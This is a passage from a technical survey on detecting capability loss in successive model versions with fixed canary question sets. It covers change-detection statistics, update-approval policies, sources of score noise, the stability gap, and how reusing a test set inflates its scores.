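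The condition can hold if the healthy range refers to the questions themselves. Suppose the reference version made 28 errors and the developers will tolerate up to four more. For a round with w errors, one valid factor is:

factor = 1 + 6 × (w/200 − 0.16)

This factor averages at most 1 as long as the expected number of errors, given the past, is no more than 32. The errors on different questions may be related in any way. An unchanged model gives a factor of 0.88 each week, so it never sets off an alarm. If the model worsens to 38 errors, the factor is 1.18. Starting from zero with a threshold of 100, the Shiryaev–Roberts form of the detector raises an alarm after 17 weeks at that level, and the CUSUM form after 28. Shin and colleagues recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts form when 100 is the only threshold that developers can justify for either form, since it is never slower. Because the method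 assumes so little about the scores, even the faster form takes 17 weeks to detect a five-point loss, which is a long delay.

### Comparing the past with the present

Some detectors need no baseline because they look for a disagreement between older and newer data. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, calculate one confidence sequence forwards from the first observation and another backwards from the latest. If nothing has changed, both should contain the same true value. The detector raises an alarm when they no longer overlap, and a one-sided version responds only to losses. If each sequence has an error probability of α, then:

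average run length ≥ 1/(2α) − 3/2

With α = 0.005, this guarantees at least 98 rounds on average before a false alarm, almost the same as for CUSUM with a threshold of 4.61. But the detector is slower because it also has to estimate the old level from the data. Suppose the weekly scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, and the model loses five points after 20 healthy weeks. With the intervals that Shekhar and Ramdas give for normal data, detection takes roughly ten weeks, compared with 2.6 for a CUSUM given the baseline. A loss in the first week or two would be nearly impossible to detect, with no record of the healthy level.

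The unlucky set causes no false alarm here because both intervals settle around 28 errors. However, the guarantee for the average run length assumes independent scores before the change, and successive versions of a model share most of their answers, so their scores are not independent.

Conformal test martingales also work without a baseline. They test whether the observations are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) give each new observation a score, such as its prediction error, and rank it among all the scores so far. If the observations are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, so no bet on the next rank makes a profit on average. The detector starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the ranks will be unusually high or low. If the data are exchangeable, the chance that its capital ever reaches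 100 is at most 1%.

Vovk and colleagues trained several algorithms to predict the quality of white wines and then switched to red ones. With a CUSUM version of the test, the median delay in detecting the switch ranged from 29 to 721 wines, depending on the algorithm and on how they scored each wine. In some runs, the capital stopped growing because red wines were no longer unusual. A canary monitor could lose sensitivity in the same way if it did not catch a lasting loss early.

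When the test is applied to whole weekly scores, it raises no systematic false alarm on the unlucky set, because identical scores share a rank and the method breaks ties at random. But it accumulates evidence slowly. Vovk and colleagues' betting rule can multiply the capital by at most 1.5 each week, so the capital needs at least 12 weeks to grow from 1 to 100. The test can also respond to harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas make this objection to conformal tests in general, and it matters for canary sets because an improvement also breaks exchangeability. Developers could bet only on falling scores, but they would still need a tolerance to ignore trivial losses.

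None of these methods is clearly best for a small weekly canary set. If the reference version is available, running it on the same questions gives an exact baseline for them, which is simpler than inferring one from past scores and usually leads to faster detection. The methods that need no baseline are more useful when the reference version is gone and only its old scores remain.

### Which version should be the reference?

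If each new version only has to match the one before it, small losses can accumulate without limit. Comparing each new version with the best past version prevents this, but luck inflates the best of many scores. Developers can correct for this by retesting that best version on questions that were not used to choose it. The original version is a baseline that cannot drift, but comparing with it can miss the loss of later gains. If a model improves from 90% to 95% and then falls back to 90%, a comparison with the original shows no loss.

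In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the consequences of such choices. They studied rules for automatically approving updates to diagnostic software. Drug researchers already called a related problem "bio-creep", in which the standard gradually declines because each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last.

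The simulated software classified patients as ill or healthy. Feng and colleagues measured its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it identified, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it cleared. A new version was acceptable if it was better on at least one measure and no more than five points worse on the other. In the simulation of gradual decline, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from version to version. Each step was acceptable, but two consecutive steps lowered both measures by 1.25 points.

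In a second simulation, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table shows the specificity of the version in use at the end of each simulation, averaged over 50 runs. Sensitivity was within half a point of these figures.

| A new version must be acceptable compared with | Gradual decline | Rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
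| Nothing, because no updates are allowed | 78.7% | 69.7% |
| The latest approved version | 71.9% | 80.1% |
| The original version | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| Every approved version | 78.1% | 79.9% |
| Every approved version, with an allowance for proven gains | 78.2% | 79.9% |

Comparing with the latest version was the worst policy under gradual decline. It approved about nine updates and lost almost seven points of specificity. Comparing with the original version prevented most of that damage but did badly when performance rose and fell, because the original was so weak that nearly any later version could pass, including many that were worse than the one they replaced. Only the policies that compared each new version with every approved one did well in both simulations.

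These stricter policies also limit the errors that come from testing many updates. One of them keeps the expected number of bad approvals in any 15-round window to at most 0.2. Each new proposal uses part of this error budget, which is restored when the proposal leaves the window. Testting a proposal against many versions uses no extra budget, because the tests start with the oldest approved version and stop at the first failure. The last policy in the table also keeps a benchmark version, which it replaces only when a new version proves better. Each replacement increases the budget for further tests.

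The protection slows good updates. When Feng and colleagues simulated a developer who offered a four-point improvement every time, average specificity over the 20 rounds was 75.3% with the strictest policy, 75.7% with the allowance for proven gains, and 77.0% with comparison to the latest version alone. A more serious failure occurred when the relative performance of the versions kept changing. Bad updates then looked good when they were tested, and the strictest policy ended with a specificity of 63.2%, compared with 77.2% for the original version. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their two stricter policies cannot control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest a thorough expert review every couple of years, with an automatic policy approving updates in between.

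Developers can compare a new version with all earlier ones without running the old models again, because they can store the old answers to the canary set. But since the questions are fixed, a version that scored well by luck keeps that advantage for as long as the set is in use. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the versions on newly collected patient data. Developers could use the original version's score as a permanent floor and add a higher benchmark only after a version has proved better on separate questions.

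Approval also requires evidence that the new version is not much worse, whereas an alarm requires evidence of a loss. Suppose an update loses 3% of items and gains another 3%, leaving its accuracy on the task unchanged. To have an 80% chance of showing that it is no more than five points worse, with a 5% error rate, developers need about 150 questions, so the running example's 200 are enough. To show that it is no more than two points worse, they need about 930. A gate with a strict tolerance and a small canary set will therefore reject many harmless updates, while an alarm based on the same set will miss many small losses.

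## What if scores move although nothing has been lost?

Canary scores can move between versions because the model samples its answers at random, training is partly random, or an old ability dips and then recovers. A larger canary set removes only some of this movement. If harmless updates move accuracy with a standard deviation of 2 points, a 5-point fall is only 2.5 standard deviations, however many questions the set contains. Developers can measure the harmless movement and allow for it, but every way of doing so delays or hides the detection of some real losses.

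"Nothing has been lost" here means no lasting loss. A version that does badly for one week is still worse for the people who use it that week, even if the next update fixes the problem.

### Why scores move

Six sources of movement matter for canary sets, and each breaks a different assumption behind the detectors.

| Source of movement | Example | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Random decoding | One version answers the same question rightly on one run and wrongly on the next | A lost item means that the model has changed |
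| Update noise | Two training runs that differ only in their random seed give different scores | Scores scatter only through the choice of questions and the sampling of answers |
| Temporary dip | Accuracy falls when training on a new task begins, then recovers | A change is permanent once it begins |
| Backward transfer | Training on a new task raises accuracy on an old one | A healthy model stays at the baseline |
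| Unfinished learning | Accuracy on the old task is still rising when monitoring begins | The baseline describes a settled model |
| Correlation between versions | A model that misses a question this week usually misses it next week | Every round brings independent evidence |

Backward transfer and unfinished learning push scores up, so they cause missed losses more often than false alarms. If developers record a baseline of 90% while the model is still improving, its score may settle at 94%. A later five-point loss brings the score to 89%, where the evidence in the running example's CUSUM is still negative, meaning it counts against a loss. Developers need to know that the improvement has stopped before they raise the baseline.

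### Three parts of the variance

The other sources add scatter. For a model that samples its answers, the variance of a canary score, as an estimate of accuracy on the whole task, has three parts:

variance = B/m + W/(m × r) + U

Here m is the number of questions and r is the number of times the model answers each one. B measures how much the chance of a right answer differs between questions, W is the average variance between repeated answers to one question, and U is the variance of update noise. More questions shrink the first two terms, and more repeats shrink only the second. Neither affects U, because if an update happens to make the model two points worse across the whole task, changing the number of questions or repeats won't remove that drop.

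For example, a model that always gets the same 80% of questions right and has an even chance on each of the other 20% has an accuracy of 90%, with B = 0.04 and W = 0.05. The table adds update noise of 2 points and gives each part as a standard deviation in percentage points. The squares of the parts add up to the square of the total.

| Questions | Runs of each | Choice of questions | Decoding | Update noise | Total |
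|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 200 | 10 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 20,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

When the canary set is fixed, chance in the choice of questions mostly makes every score too high or too low by the same amount. Scores still vary from week to week because chance also affects which canary answers an update changes.

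Update noise limits how small a loss any canary set can reliably detect in a single round. An 80% chance of catching a loss at a 5% false-alarm rate requires a fall of 2.487 standard deviations, which is 5.0 points when the standard deviation is 2 points. If the reference version also came from one noisy update, the difference between the two versions has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and the required fall rises to 7.0 points.

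CUSUM raises too many false alarms if developers ignore U. In the running example, with 200 fresh questions a week and a threshold of 4.61, a false alarm occurs about every 500 weeks without update noise, but about every 50 weeks with update noise of 2 points. With the same noise, enlarging the set to 2,000 questions shortens the interval to about 11 weeks, because a harmless three-point dip then adds enough evidence to raise an alarm in a single round.

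The remedy is to put the total variance into the evidence. If σ is the total standard deviation and the feared fall is 5 points, then for roughly bell-shaped scores:

evidence = (5/σ²) × (baseline − score − 2.5)

With σ = 2.9 and the same threshold, false alarms return to about one every 500 weeks, and the average delay in detecting a fall to 85% is 3.8 weeks instead of 2.6. Adding more questions could shorten this delay, but not below about 2.1 weeks.

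### How large is update noise in language models?

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest measurements. They cover the last 30 checkpoints, or saved versions, of four OLMo 2 language models, taken 1,000 training steps apart. The table gives the standard deviation of the scores as a percentage of the average score. On a task with 90% average accuracy, 2% would mean a standard deviation of 1.8 points.

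| Benchmark | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 1.0 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 15.3 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.4 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 3.7 |
| MBPP (programming) | 25.1 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 4.7 |

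Noise varies enough between tasks that each canary set needs its own estimate. The figures for small models on mathematics and programming look large partly because they are divided by low averages. All the checkpoints also come from the end of a single pretraining run on general text, so they may understate the effect of a weekly update with unfamiliar material. The estimates could also be too high, because they count any real improvement over those last steps as noise.

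Heineman and colleagues also trained 20 models with about a billion parameters each, changing the random starting weights in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. The benchmarks whose scores varied a lot across these models were mostly the same ones whose scores fluctuated between checkpoints of a single run. Developers can therefore identify noisy canary sets by comparing scores from neighbouring checkpoints, which require no extra training.

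When Heineman and colleagues drew random subsets of six benchmarks, reliability improved up to about 1,000 questions, after which the gains shrank for some benchmarks. A machine-written benchmark of about 30,000 questions was noisier from checkpoint to checkpoint than 300 questions from ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a team had been choosing between checkpoints with only 36 questions, and that its best scores fell by 7 to 11 points when it retested with 500 samples. That team did need a larger set, because most of the error came from the small sample and from picking the highest scores.

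The random seed alone can change scores more than the choice of questions does. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned open models to reason in Greek and ran one configuration three times, changing only the seed. On 1,000 questions, with no randomness in the answers, the runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The standard deviation is 4.4 points, but with only three runs, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 28. Every effect of data and training recipe that they had been interpreting as real was smaller than the 7.7-point gap between seeds.

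The low run's losses were uneven. It failed to produce the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two runs, and its logic score fell by about 20 points. A canary monitor should raise an alarm for such a version, even though chance produced it. The recipe sometimes fails badly, and a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4.4 points describes such failures poorly.

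Scores seem to vary much less with other training methods. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), the scores of three training runs on mathematics problems had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. Decoding noise in the same study was 0.2 to 1.2 points, even though the models answered each question 32 times. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) tested the same checkpoints repeatedly and found that scores varied by 0.5 to 1.3 points in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, but by 4.2 to 5.6 points in one with 4 billion. No standard allowance will therefore suit all models, so developers need to measure how much the scores of one unchanged version vary, and then measure the noise of their own updates.

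An unchanged version can also score differently on different hardware. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) reports that moving the same weights to another type of GPU changed their loss on text by up to 0.0045 bits per byte. The shift largely cancels out if developers test the new and reference versions in the same session. The reference version then serves as a control, because any change in its score comes from the hardware, the prompts or the scoring.

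### Temporary dips and the stability gap

Some scores fall during an update and recover before it ends. De Lange and colleagues discovered how large these drops could be by testing networks after every training step instead of only at the end of each task. The networks used experience replay, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into the new training data.

On Split-MiniImagenet, a sequence of 20 tasks with five kinds of image each, average accuracy over all tasks was 32.9% at the end. De Lange and colleagues also recorded the lowest accuracy each old task reached after the network had learned it, and these minimums averaged 0.5%. Nearly every old task therefore fell to near-zero accuracy at some point, though not all at the same time.

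Less frequent tests missed much of this. The table gives the average minimum accuracy on old tasks, in percent, for the same training tested at different intervals. Split-MNIST is the sequence of handwritten digits from the experiment on set size.

| Training steps between tests | Split-MNIST | Split-MiniImagenet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 77.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 91.3 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 91.3 | 3.6 |

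On Split-MNIST, testing every 100 steps hid the dips almost completely. In two of five runs on Split-CIFAR10, another set of image tasks, testing at the same interval missed a fall to zero on one task. Whether a test catches a dip can therefore depend on the random seed.

De Lange and colleagues attribute the dip to an imbalance between the gradients from old and new examples, which determine how training changes the parameters. When training on a new task begins, the network already fits its stored old examples well, so they produce almost no gradient, while the new examples produce a large one. The first steps therefore follow the new task's gradient almost entirely and damage performance on the old tasks. As errors on the stored examples grow, so does their gradient, and the network learns the old tasks again, so much of the old-task performance measured at the end of an update has been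 relearned rather than retained.

The dip was deeper when the new task was less like the old one. When De Lange and colleagues increased the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees in an experiment with rotated digits, final accuracy fell by 6.6 points, while the average minimum fell from 94.3% to 69.2%. They also found dips with methods that penalise changes to important parameters or to the network's outputs. Methods that reserve separate parts of a network for each task avoid these dips because later training does not change the old parts.

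Better replay cannot remove the dip. In *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) trained a network on all the data from every task so far, the ideal that replay tries to approximate. Accuracy on the first task still dropped sharply each time a new task arrived. They conclude that the path of training matters as well as its goal, and cite evidence that a path without the dip usually exists. Their first attempt to find one, which combined replay with a rule that blocks harmful parameter changes, brought no clear and consistent benefit.

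A more recent method makes the change of goal gradual. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, begin an update with the old training objective and blend in the new one:

objective = (1 − α) × old objective + α × new objective

The weight α rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a chosen number of steps. Patil and colleagues report that this reduces the temporary collapse after a change of task and improves the balance between old and new abilities. But once α reaches 1, the objective no longer protects the old task, so the method can reduce the early collapse and still leave a lasting loss of old abilities after a long update.

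For a weekly canary monitor, the stability gap matters most if an update is short, if developers stop it early, or if people use the model while it is learning. Scores also recover only if the model has something to relearn from, such as replayed examples. When De Lange and colleagues trained on Split-MiniImagenet without replay, accuracy on old tasks again fell to zero, and final average accuracy was only 3.3%.

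### Correlation between successive versions

Successive versions resemble each other more when each update changes fewer answers. Suppose each weekly update in the running example turns two right answers wrong and two wrong answers right. Accuracy stays at 90% in the long run, but each of the 20 wrong answers has only a 10% chance of becoming right in a given week, so a question that the model begins to miss stays wrong for ten weeks on average.

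If all questions behave alike, the correlation between one week's score and the next is then 1 − 2/20 − 2/180, or 0.89. A model with 27 errors this week will have about 26 next week, whereas independent scores would return to 20 on average. CUSUM counts both weeks as separate evidence of a loss. The effect on averages is severe. For a steady correlation φ that fades geometrically, the variance of a long-run average is larger than for independent scores by this factor:

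(1 + φ) / (1 − φ)

With φ = 0.89, the factor is 17, so a year of 52 scores estimates the long-run level about as precisely as three independent scores would.

In the extreme case, the score has no tendency to return to its earlier level. If each update adds an independent change with a standard deviation of 1 point, and later updates don't reverse it, the score will have moved by about 5 points after 25 weekly updates. Dismissing this as noise would be a mistake, because a lasting five-point fall hurts users as much when it builds up from random changes as when it comes from a single bad update. A more tolerant detector is justified only for movement that tends to reverse itself.

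### Comparing a learning network with its own checkpoints

Change-point detection needs a stable way to score data, but scores from a network that is still learning would drift as it improved, even if the data stayed the same. *Sequential Changepoint Detection in Neural Networks with Checkpoints* (Titsias, Sygnowski and Chen, 2020) solves this by saving a copy of the network, leaving it unchanged while the original continues to learn, and using the copy to score later data. If those data are independent draws from one distribution, so are the scores.

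Their detector collects scores over a fixed window and considers each possible dividing point, except those too near the ends. It compares two explanations of the scores, one in which the mean and variance stay the same throughout and one in which both may change at the dividing point. If the second fits much better, the detector declares a change.

To limit false alarms over many windows, Titsias and colleagues make each test stricter than the last. With a total false-alarm limit δ, test number i, counting from zero, may use:

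δ(i) = (1 − η) × η^i × δ

These allowances add up to less than δ, however many tests follow. With δ = 5% and their setting of η = 0.99, the first test has an allowance of 0.05% and the hundredth about 0.018%. But changes become harder to detect the longer the data stay stable.

Titsias and colleagues' detector signals to a network when its training data have switched to a new task. It was not built to detect forgetting, and could not do so even if a canary set replaced the data stream, because a frozen network does not forget. The detector could still help developers who do not control the order of the training data, by signalling when a new task has begun and scores are likely to dip.

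### What the remedies can hide

**Calibrating on harmless updates.** Developers can estimate update noise by repeating an update with different seeds, or by training further on familiar material, and measuring the spread in canary scores. They can use the same runs to set the limit for an update gate. Ten such updates give only a rough estimate: if their standard deviation is 2 points, the true value could plausibly be between 1.4 and 3.7. In tests by Heineman and colleagues, 20 checkpoints were usually enough to come within 20% of the noise measured on 30, but the 20 were drawn from those 30. With 20 independent updates, the chance of coming within 20% of the true value is about 78%.

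The greater danger is that some of the updates assumed to be harmless did harm. If 19 updates have a standard deviation of 2 points and one more causes a ten-point loss, the standard deviation estimated from all 20 rises to about 3 points. An alarm line at 2.5 standard deviations then moves from 5 points to more than 7, and the monitor will miss losses of 5 to 7 points that it should have caught. Developers should therefore use a larger, separate test to check that the updates are harmless. Familiar training material causes the opposite error. It probably moves the model less than new material will, so the alarm line will be too low.

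**Scoring only settled checkpoints.** If developers wait until the end of an update to score the model, most temporary dips will have passed. Heineman and colleagues also found that averaging the scores of several late checkpoints made comparisons more reliable. For an average over 30 benchmarks, small models ranked 71.3% of pairs of training data sets in the same order as large models did, up from 68.9% without checkpoint averaging. But checkpoints from one update share its seed and data, so averaging them cannot remove the noise between separate updates. The averaged score can also be misleading if users will receive only the last checkpoint.

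Waiting hides any harm to people who use the model during the update. It can also hide lasting losses if developers train until the canary score recovers and then stop, because a noisy score will eventually reach its old level by chance. Developers can avoid this by fixing the number of training steps in advance or by using only the new task to judge whether training has settled.

A monitor can wait for two low scores in a row before raising an alarm. If harmless dips cross the alarm line in 5% of weeks, independently of one another, a single-week rule gives a false alarm every 20 weeks on average, and a two-week rule gives one about every 420. But the two-week rule also takes longer to detect a real loss. With the running example's line at 28 errors, a lasting fall to 85% crosses it in about 68% of weeks, so the single-week rule detects the loss after 1.5 weeks on average and the two-week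 rule after 3.6.

The two-week rule will never detect a severe loss that lasts for only one version, or a loss that appears every other week. Developers can add a much lower threshold that triggers an alarm at once. Correlation between successive scores also causes false alarms, because a harmless dip that usually lasts for weeks will trigger the rule. Running the same version twice does not prevent this, since it averages out only the randomness in decoding.

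**Modelling the correlation.** Instead of adding up raw scores, a detector can add up the part that last week's score did not predict:

surprise(t) = shortfall(t) − φ × shortfall(t − 1)

In the example with φ = 0.89, surprises have a standard deviation of about 1 point, so a sudden five-point fall stands out at once. But if the score stays at its new level, each later surprise is only about 0.6 points, because the model of the correlation now predicts most of the shortfall (the baseline minus the score). Gradual losses are harder to see. If accuracy falls by half a point a week, the loss reaches 5 points after ten weeks, but the surprise in the tenth week is only 1 point.

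The value of φ is also hard to estimate. After a year of weekly scores, an estimate of 0.89 has a margin of about 0.12 either way, so the developers could hardly tell whether low scores tend to recover at all. A slow loss in those data pushes the estimate towards 1, which makes the loss harder to detect. Records of individual questions are more informative. In the example, they would contain about 100 recoveries from some 1,000 weekly opportunities, enough to estimate the 10% recovery rate to within about 2 percentage points. Developers could then see when lost items began to stay lost for longer than usual.

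**Looking for temporary changes.** Where even a brief loss does harm, the aim is to catch it before it ends. Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky (2023), in *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration*, argue that the usual average run length and average delay can be the wrong measures for this. They prefer to maximise the chance of detection within a deadline, while limiting the chance of a false alarm in any stretch of m observations, given that none has occurred before it. If that limit is α, the average run length is at least:

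1 + m × (1/α − 1)

Limiting the chance of a false alarm to 5% in any four weeks guarantees an average of at least 77 weeks before a false alarm. A long average doesn't guarantee a similar limit, because false alarms can still be likely in some periods.

Sokolov and colleagues show that CUSUM, a CUSUM restricted to recent observations and a moving sum over a fixed window can all be derived from the same principle, with different assumptions about how long a change lasts. In the running example, a moving sum might raise an alarm at 106 errors in four weeks, when 80 are normal. A single week with 50 errors brings the sum to 110 and triggers the alarm. But if the set is fixed and the answers don't vary, a lasting rise from 20 errors a week to 24 brings the sum to only 96, which never triggers it. A CUSUM set to detect a drop to 88% accuracy rises by 0.42 a week on the same scores and raises an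 alarm in week 11.

An ordinary CUSUM also reacts to severe temporary losses. A round with 50 errors adds 11.7 to the running total, far more than a threshold of 4.61, but the total does not show whether the loss will last. For developers who test each version before release, the simplest policy is to hold back any version whose score falls severely, whatever the cause, and to use CUSUM for smaller losses that become detectable only over several rounds.

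## Does a canary set stay valid when it is used again and again?

A canary set becomes less trustworthy each time developers use its score to choose which version to keep, even if none of its questions enter training. Choosing the best of 20 equally good versions on 200 questions can inflate the score by about four points, nearly as much as the drop developers are trying to detect. Developers can slow this decline by revealing less after each test, such as only pass or fail, and by checking the result on questions that have played no part in any decision. Canary sets also become less reliable when questions leak into training or correct answers go out of date, so they need new questions from time to time.

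### How selection favours the test questions

Suppose developers train 20 candidate updates, all with 90% accuracy on an old task, and ship the one with the best canary score. If the candidates make independent errors, the best one will answer about 188 of the 200 canary questions correctly, or 94%, but it would get 90% on new questions. If the true accuracy of all 20 candidates had fallen to 86%, the best would still score about 90%, and the canary set would show no loss.

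Candidates trained from the same version share most of their answers, which makes the effect smaller. If each update turns 1% of answers wrong and another 1% right, the best of 20 candidates will appear to gain about 1.9 points.

An update gate selects in the same way, one version at a time. The system in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026), for example, uses a 200-item test suite to decide whether to keep or undo each round of training. Suppose a gate undoes every update that lowers the canary score, and that a typical update turns two right answers wrong and two wrong ones right without changing accuracy on the task. The gate will undo about 40% of these harmless updates and keep those that happen not to lower the score. After ten weeks, the canary score will be about 93%, although task accuracy is still 90%. If task accuracy then falls to 85%, the canary score will fall only to about 88%.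 At that score, the running example's CUSUM accumulates almost no evidence of a loss.

### Why counting the tests is not enough

If developers choose all their versions before seeing any results, they can allow for the number of tests. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound for k versions and m independent questions:

chance that any score is off by more than ε ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²m)

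Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest error to expect:

ε = √(ln(40k) / 2m)

With 200 questions, the error bound ε is 9.6 points for one version and 16.3 points for 1,000. This bound is conservative because it holds at any accuracy. At 90% accuracy, the normal approximation gives 4.2 points for one version and 8.6 for 1,000. Both bounds grow only with the square root of log k, where k is the number of versions, so testing 1,000 versions instead of one roughly doubles the error.

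The bound fails once later versions depend on earlier results, as Blum and Hardt show with an attack. Suppose a participant who knows nothing about 200 true-or-false questions submits 1,000 sets of random answers. The best set will score about 61%. The participant can do better by taking every set that scored at least 50% and answering each question by majority vote. On average, these sets match the answer key slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines their small advantages. The combined answers score about 89% on the 200 questions but 50% on any others. That is an error of 39 points, while the bound allows about 16.

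The bound counts only the 1,001 sets of answers that the participant submitted, but it should count every set that the participant might have submitted after different results, and there are vastly more of those. Under this attack, the error grows with √(k/m) instead of √(log k/m). Developers who combine every training setting that raised the canary score unintentionally run a milder version of this attack.

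Keeping the questions secret is not enough to keep a reused canary set valid, because the scores reveal information about the questions. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AI agents that revise their own software, and recommends either fresh test data for each round or a method designed for reuse. By the paper's formula, a developer who tests one update a week for a year needs about 5,600 new questions every week to be 95% confident that every measured improvement is accurate to within five points.

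### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

A reusable holdout is a test set that developers can consult many times because an algorithm limits what they learn from it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose an algorithm called Thresholdout, which uses an open data set and a guarded one. The algorithm compares each new model's average scores on the two sets. If the scores differ by less than a threshold with random noise added, the developers receive only the open set's score. If they differ by more, the developers receive the guarded set's score with noise added, and the algorithm deducts one unit from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, the developers need a new guarded set.

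Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the danger with random data. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random features and a label chosen by coin toss, so no model could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept the 500 features most strongly correlated with the label in training, provided the test set confirmed the correlations. The resulting model scored over 63% on that same test set. When the analyst could access the test set only through Thresholdout, this overfitting disappeared. In a second experiment, where 20 features were informative, the analyst still found a good model using Thresholdout.

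A canary set has no matching training set, so developers would need a second set of questions for everyday use, which is difficult when the sets are small. With 200 questions in each set, scores would differ by more than four points by chance in about 18% of pairs, and for those pairs a four-point threshold would use up the budget on harmless versions.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder releases even less information. It reports a new score only if a model beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. With a two-point margin there can be at most about 50 improvements, which limits how much the replies reveal. The Ladder's error is of order (log k/m)^(1/3), so the number of questions needed for error ε grows with 1/ε³ instead of 1/ε². If several teams receive separate feedback, that number also grows in proportion to the number of teams, according to *Toward a Better Understanding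 of Leaderboard* (2015).

The table shows what the published bounds require for an error of at most five points with 95% confidence.

| Method | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| One version, tested once | 740 |
| 1,000 versions, all chosen in advance | 2,100 |
| The Ladder, 1,000 versions chosen as results arrive | about 350,000 |
| Thresholdout, the same, with a budget of one | about 7 million |

These figures are for the worst case, and Dwork and colleagues warn that the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use. The methods can do well with far less data. When Blum and Hardt ran their attack on 4,000 labels, a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin showed only a small bias. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle machine-learning competition, this version produced almost the same ranking as the organisers' system.

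The Ladder is still the wrong tool for raising an alarm because it only tracks the best version so far. A version that has lost ten points gets the same reply as one that has lost nothing. Dwork and colleagues' second algorithm, SparseValidate, suits a canary monitor better. It answers each query only yes or no and limits the number of failures. Suppose developers report only pass or fail each week and agree to replace the set after the fourth failure. By week 52, there are about 22,000 possible histories of the 51 earlier results, compared with 2^51 if failures were unlimited. Keeping the error within five points for that week's version then takes about 2,700 questions instead of 7,800. A canary set therefore stays valid longer if versions rarely fail.

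### How much harm does reuse do in practice?

Ordinary reuse has done much less damage than the worst case. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. For each kind of model, they tried 30 combinations of training settings and random seed, and compared choosing the best combination on the test set with choosing it on separate data. Choosing on the test set inflated scores but barely changed the ranking of the models. In 20 of the 24 cases they report in detail, the inflation was smaller than the normal variation between runs. On the two image benchmarks, both methods chose the same combination in over 40% of runs.

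AI agents that develop models can also reuse a test set without much harm. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had such agents improve models on eight data sets, in some cases for hundreds of rounds. Scores on the reused data stayed close to scores on data that the agents never saw. The agents did just as well when they were told only whether each model had beaten the previous best. If that is true more generally, developers lose little by replacing exact scores with pass-or-fail results.

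These results are less reassuring for small canary sets. The test sets in Bertran and colleagues' study had at least 5,000 examples. With 5,000 examples, 50 tests and up to seven improvements, their guarantee allows an error of 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 points at the seventh. For a canary set of 200 questions, the same formula gives 11.9 and 23.5 points.

Watching many tasks at once may also weaken the protection. Blum and Hardt suggest that overfitting is rare because researchers respond mainly to clear improvements over the previous best. But Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, point out that with several tasks, many more versions can be best at some task. They prove that the test size needed in the worst case rises from order log k to order √k once the number of tasks reaches a multiple of log k. When they attacked four collections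 of language-model tests, the attacker's model came first on the reused questions but not on unseen ones in 95% of trials with feedback on each task, and in 49% with feedback on only the overall score. They leave open how often this happens without a deliberate attack. A developer with 50 canary sets would reveal much less by reporting only whether the whole round passed than by publishing all 50 scores.

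### Approving updates on the same test data

Feng's earlier simulations of bio-creep assumed new patient data for testing each update. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) consider what to do when hospitals cannot collect new data that often. In their setup, a developer submits a series of updates and learns only whether each one has been approved. The next update may depend on that answer, so the possible tests form a tree, with twice as many tests at each step as at the one before. A series of 15 updates has 32,767 possible tests in total.

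The simplest safe rule, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate equally among all the tests in the tree. If the chance of any wrong approval is limited to 10%, each of the 32,767 tests gets about 0.0003%, so only a very clear improvement can pass. Feng and colleagues give more likely tests a larger share and reuse the share of every approved update. They can reuse it because a correct approval uses up none of the permitted error, and after a wrong one, the error that the limit counts has already happened. In their simulations, 80% of an approved update's share passed to the next test, 80% of the remainder to the one after, and so on.

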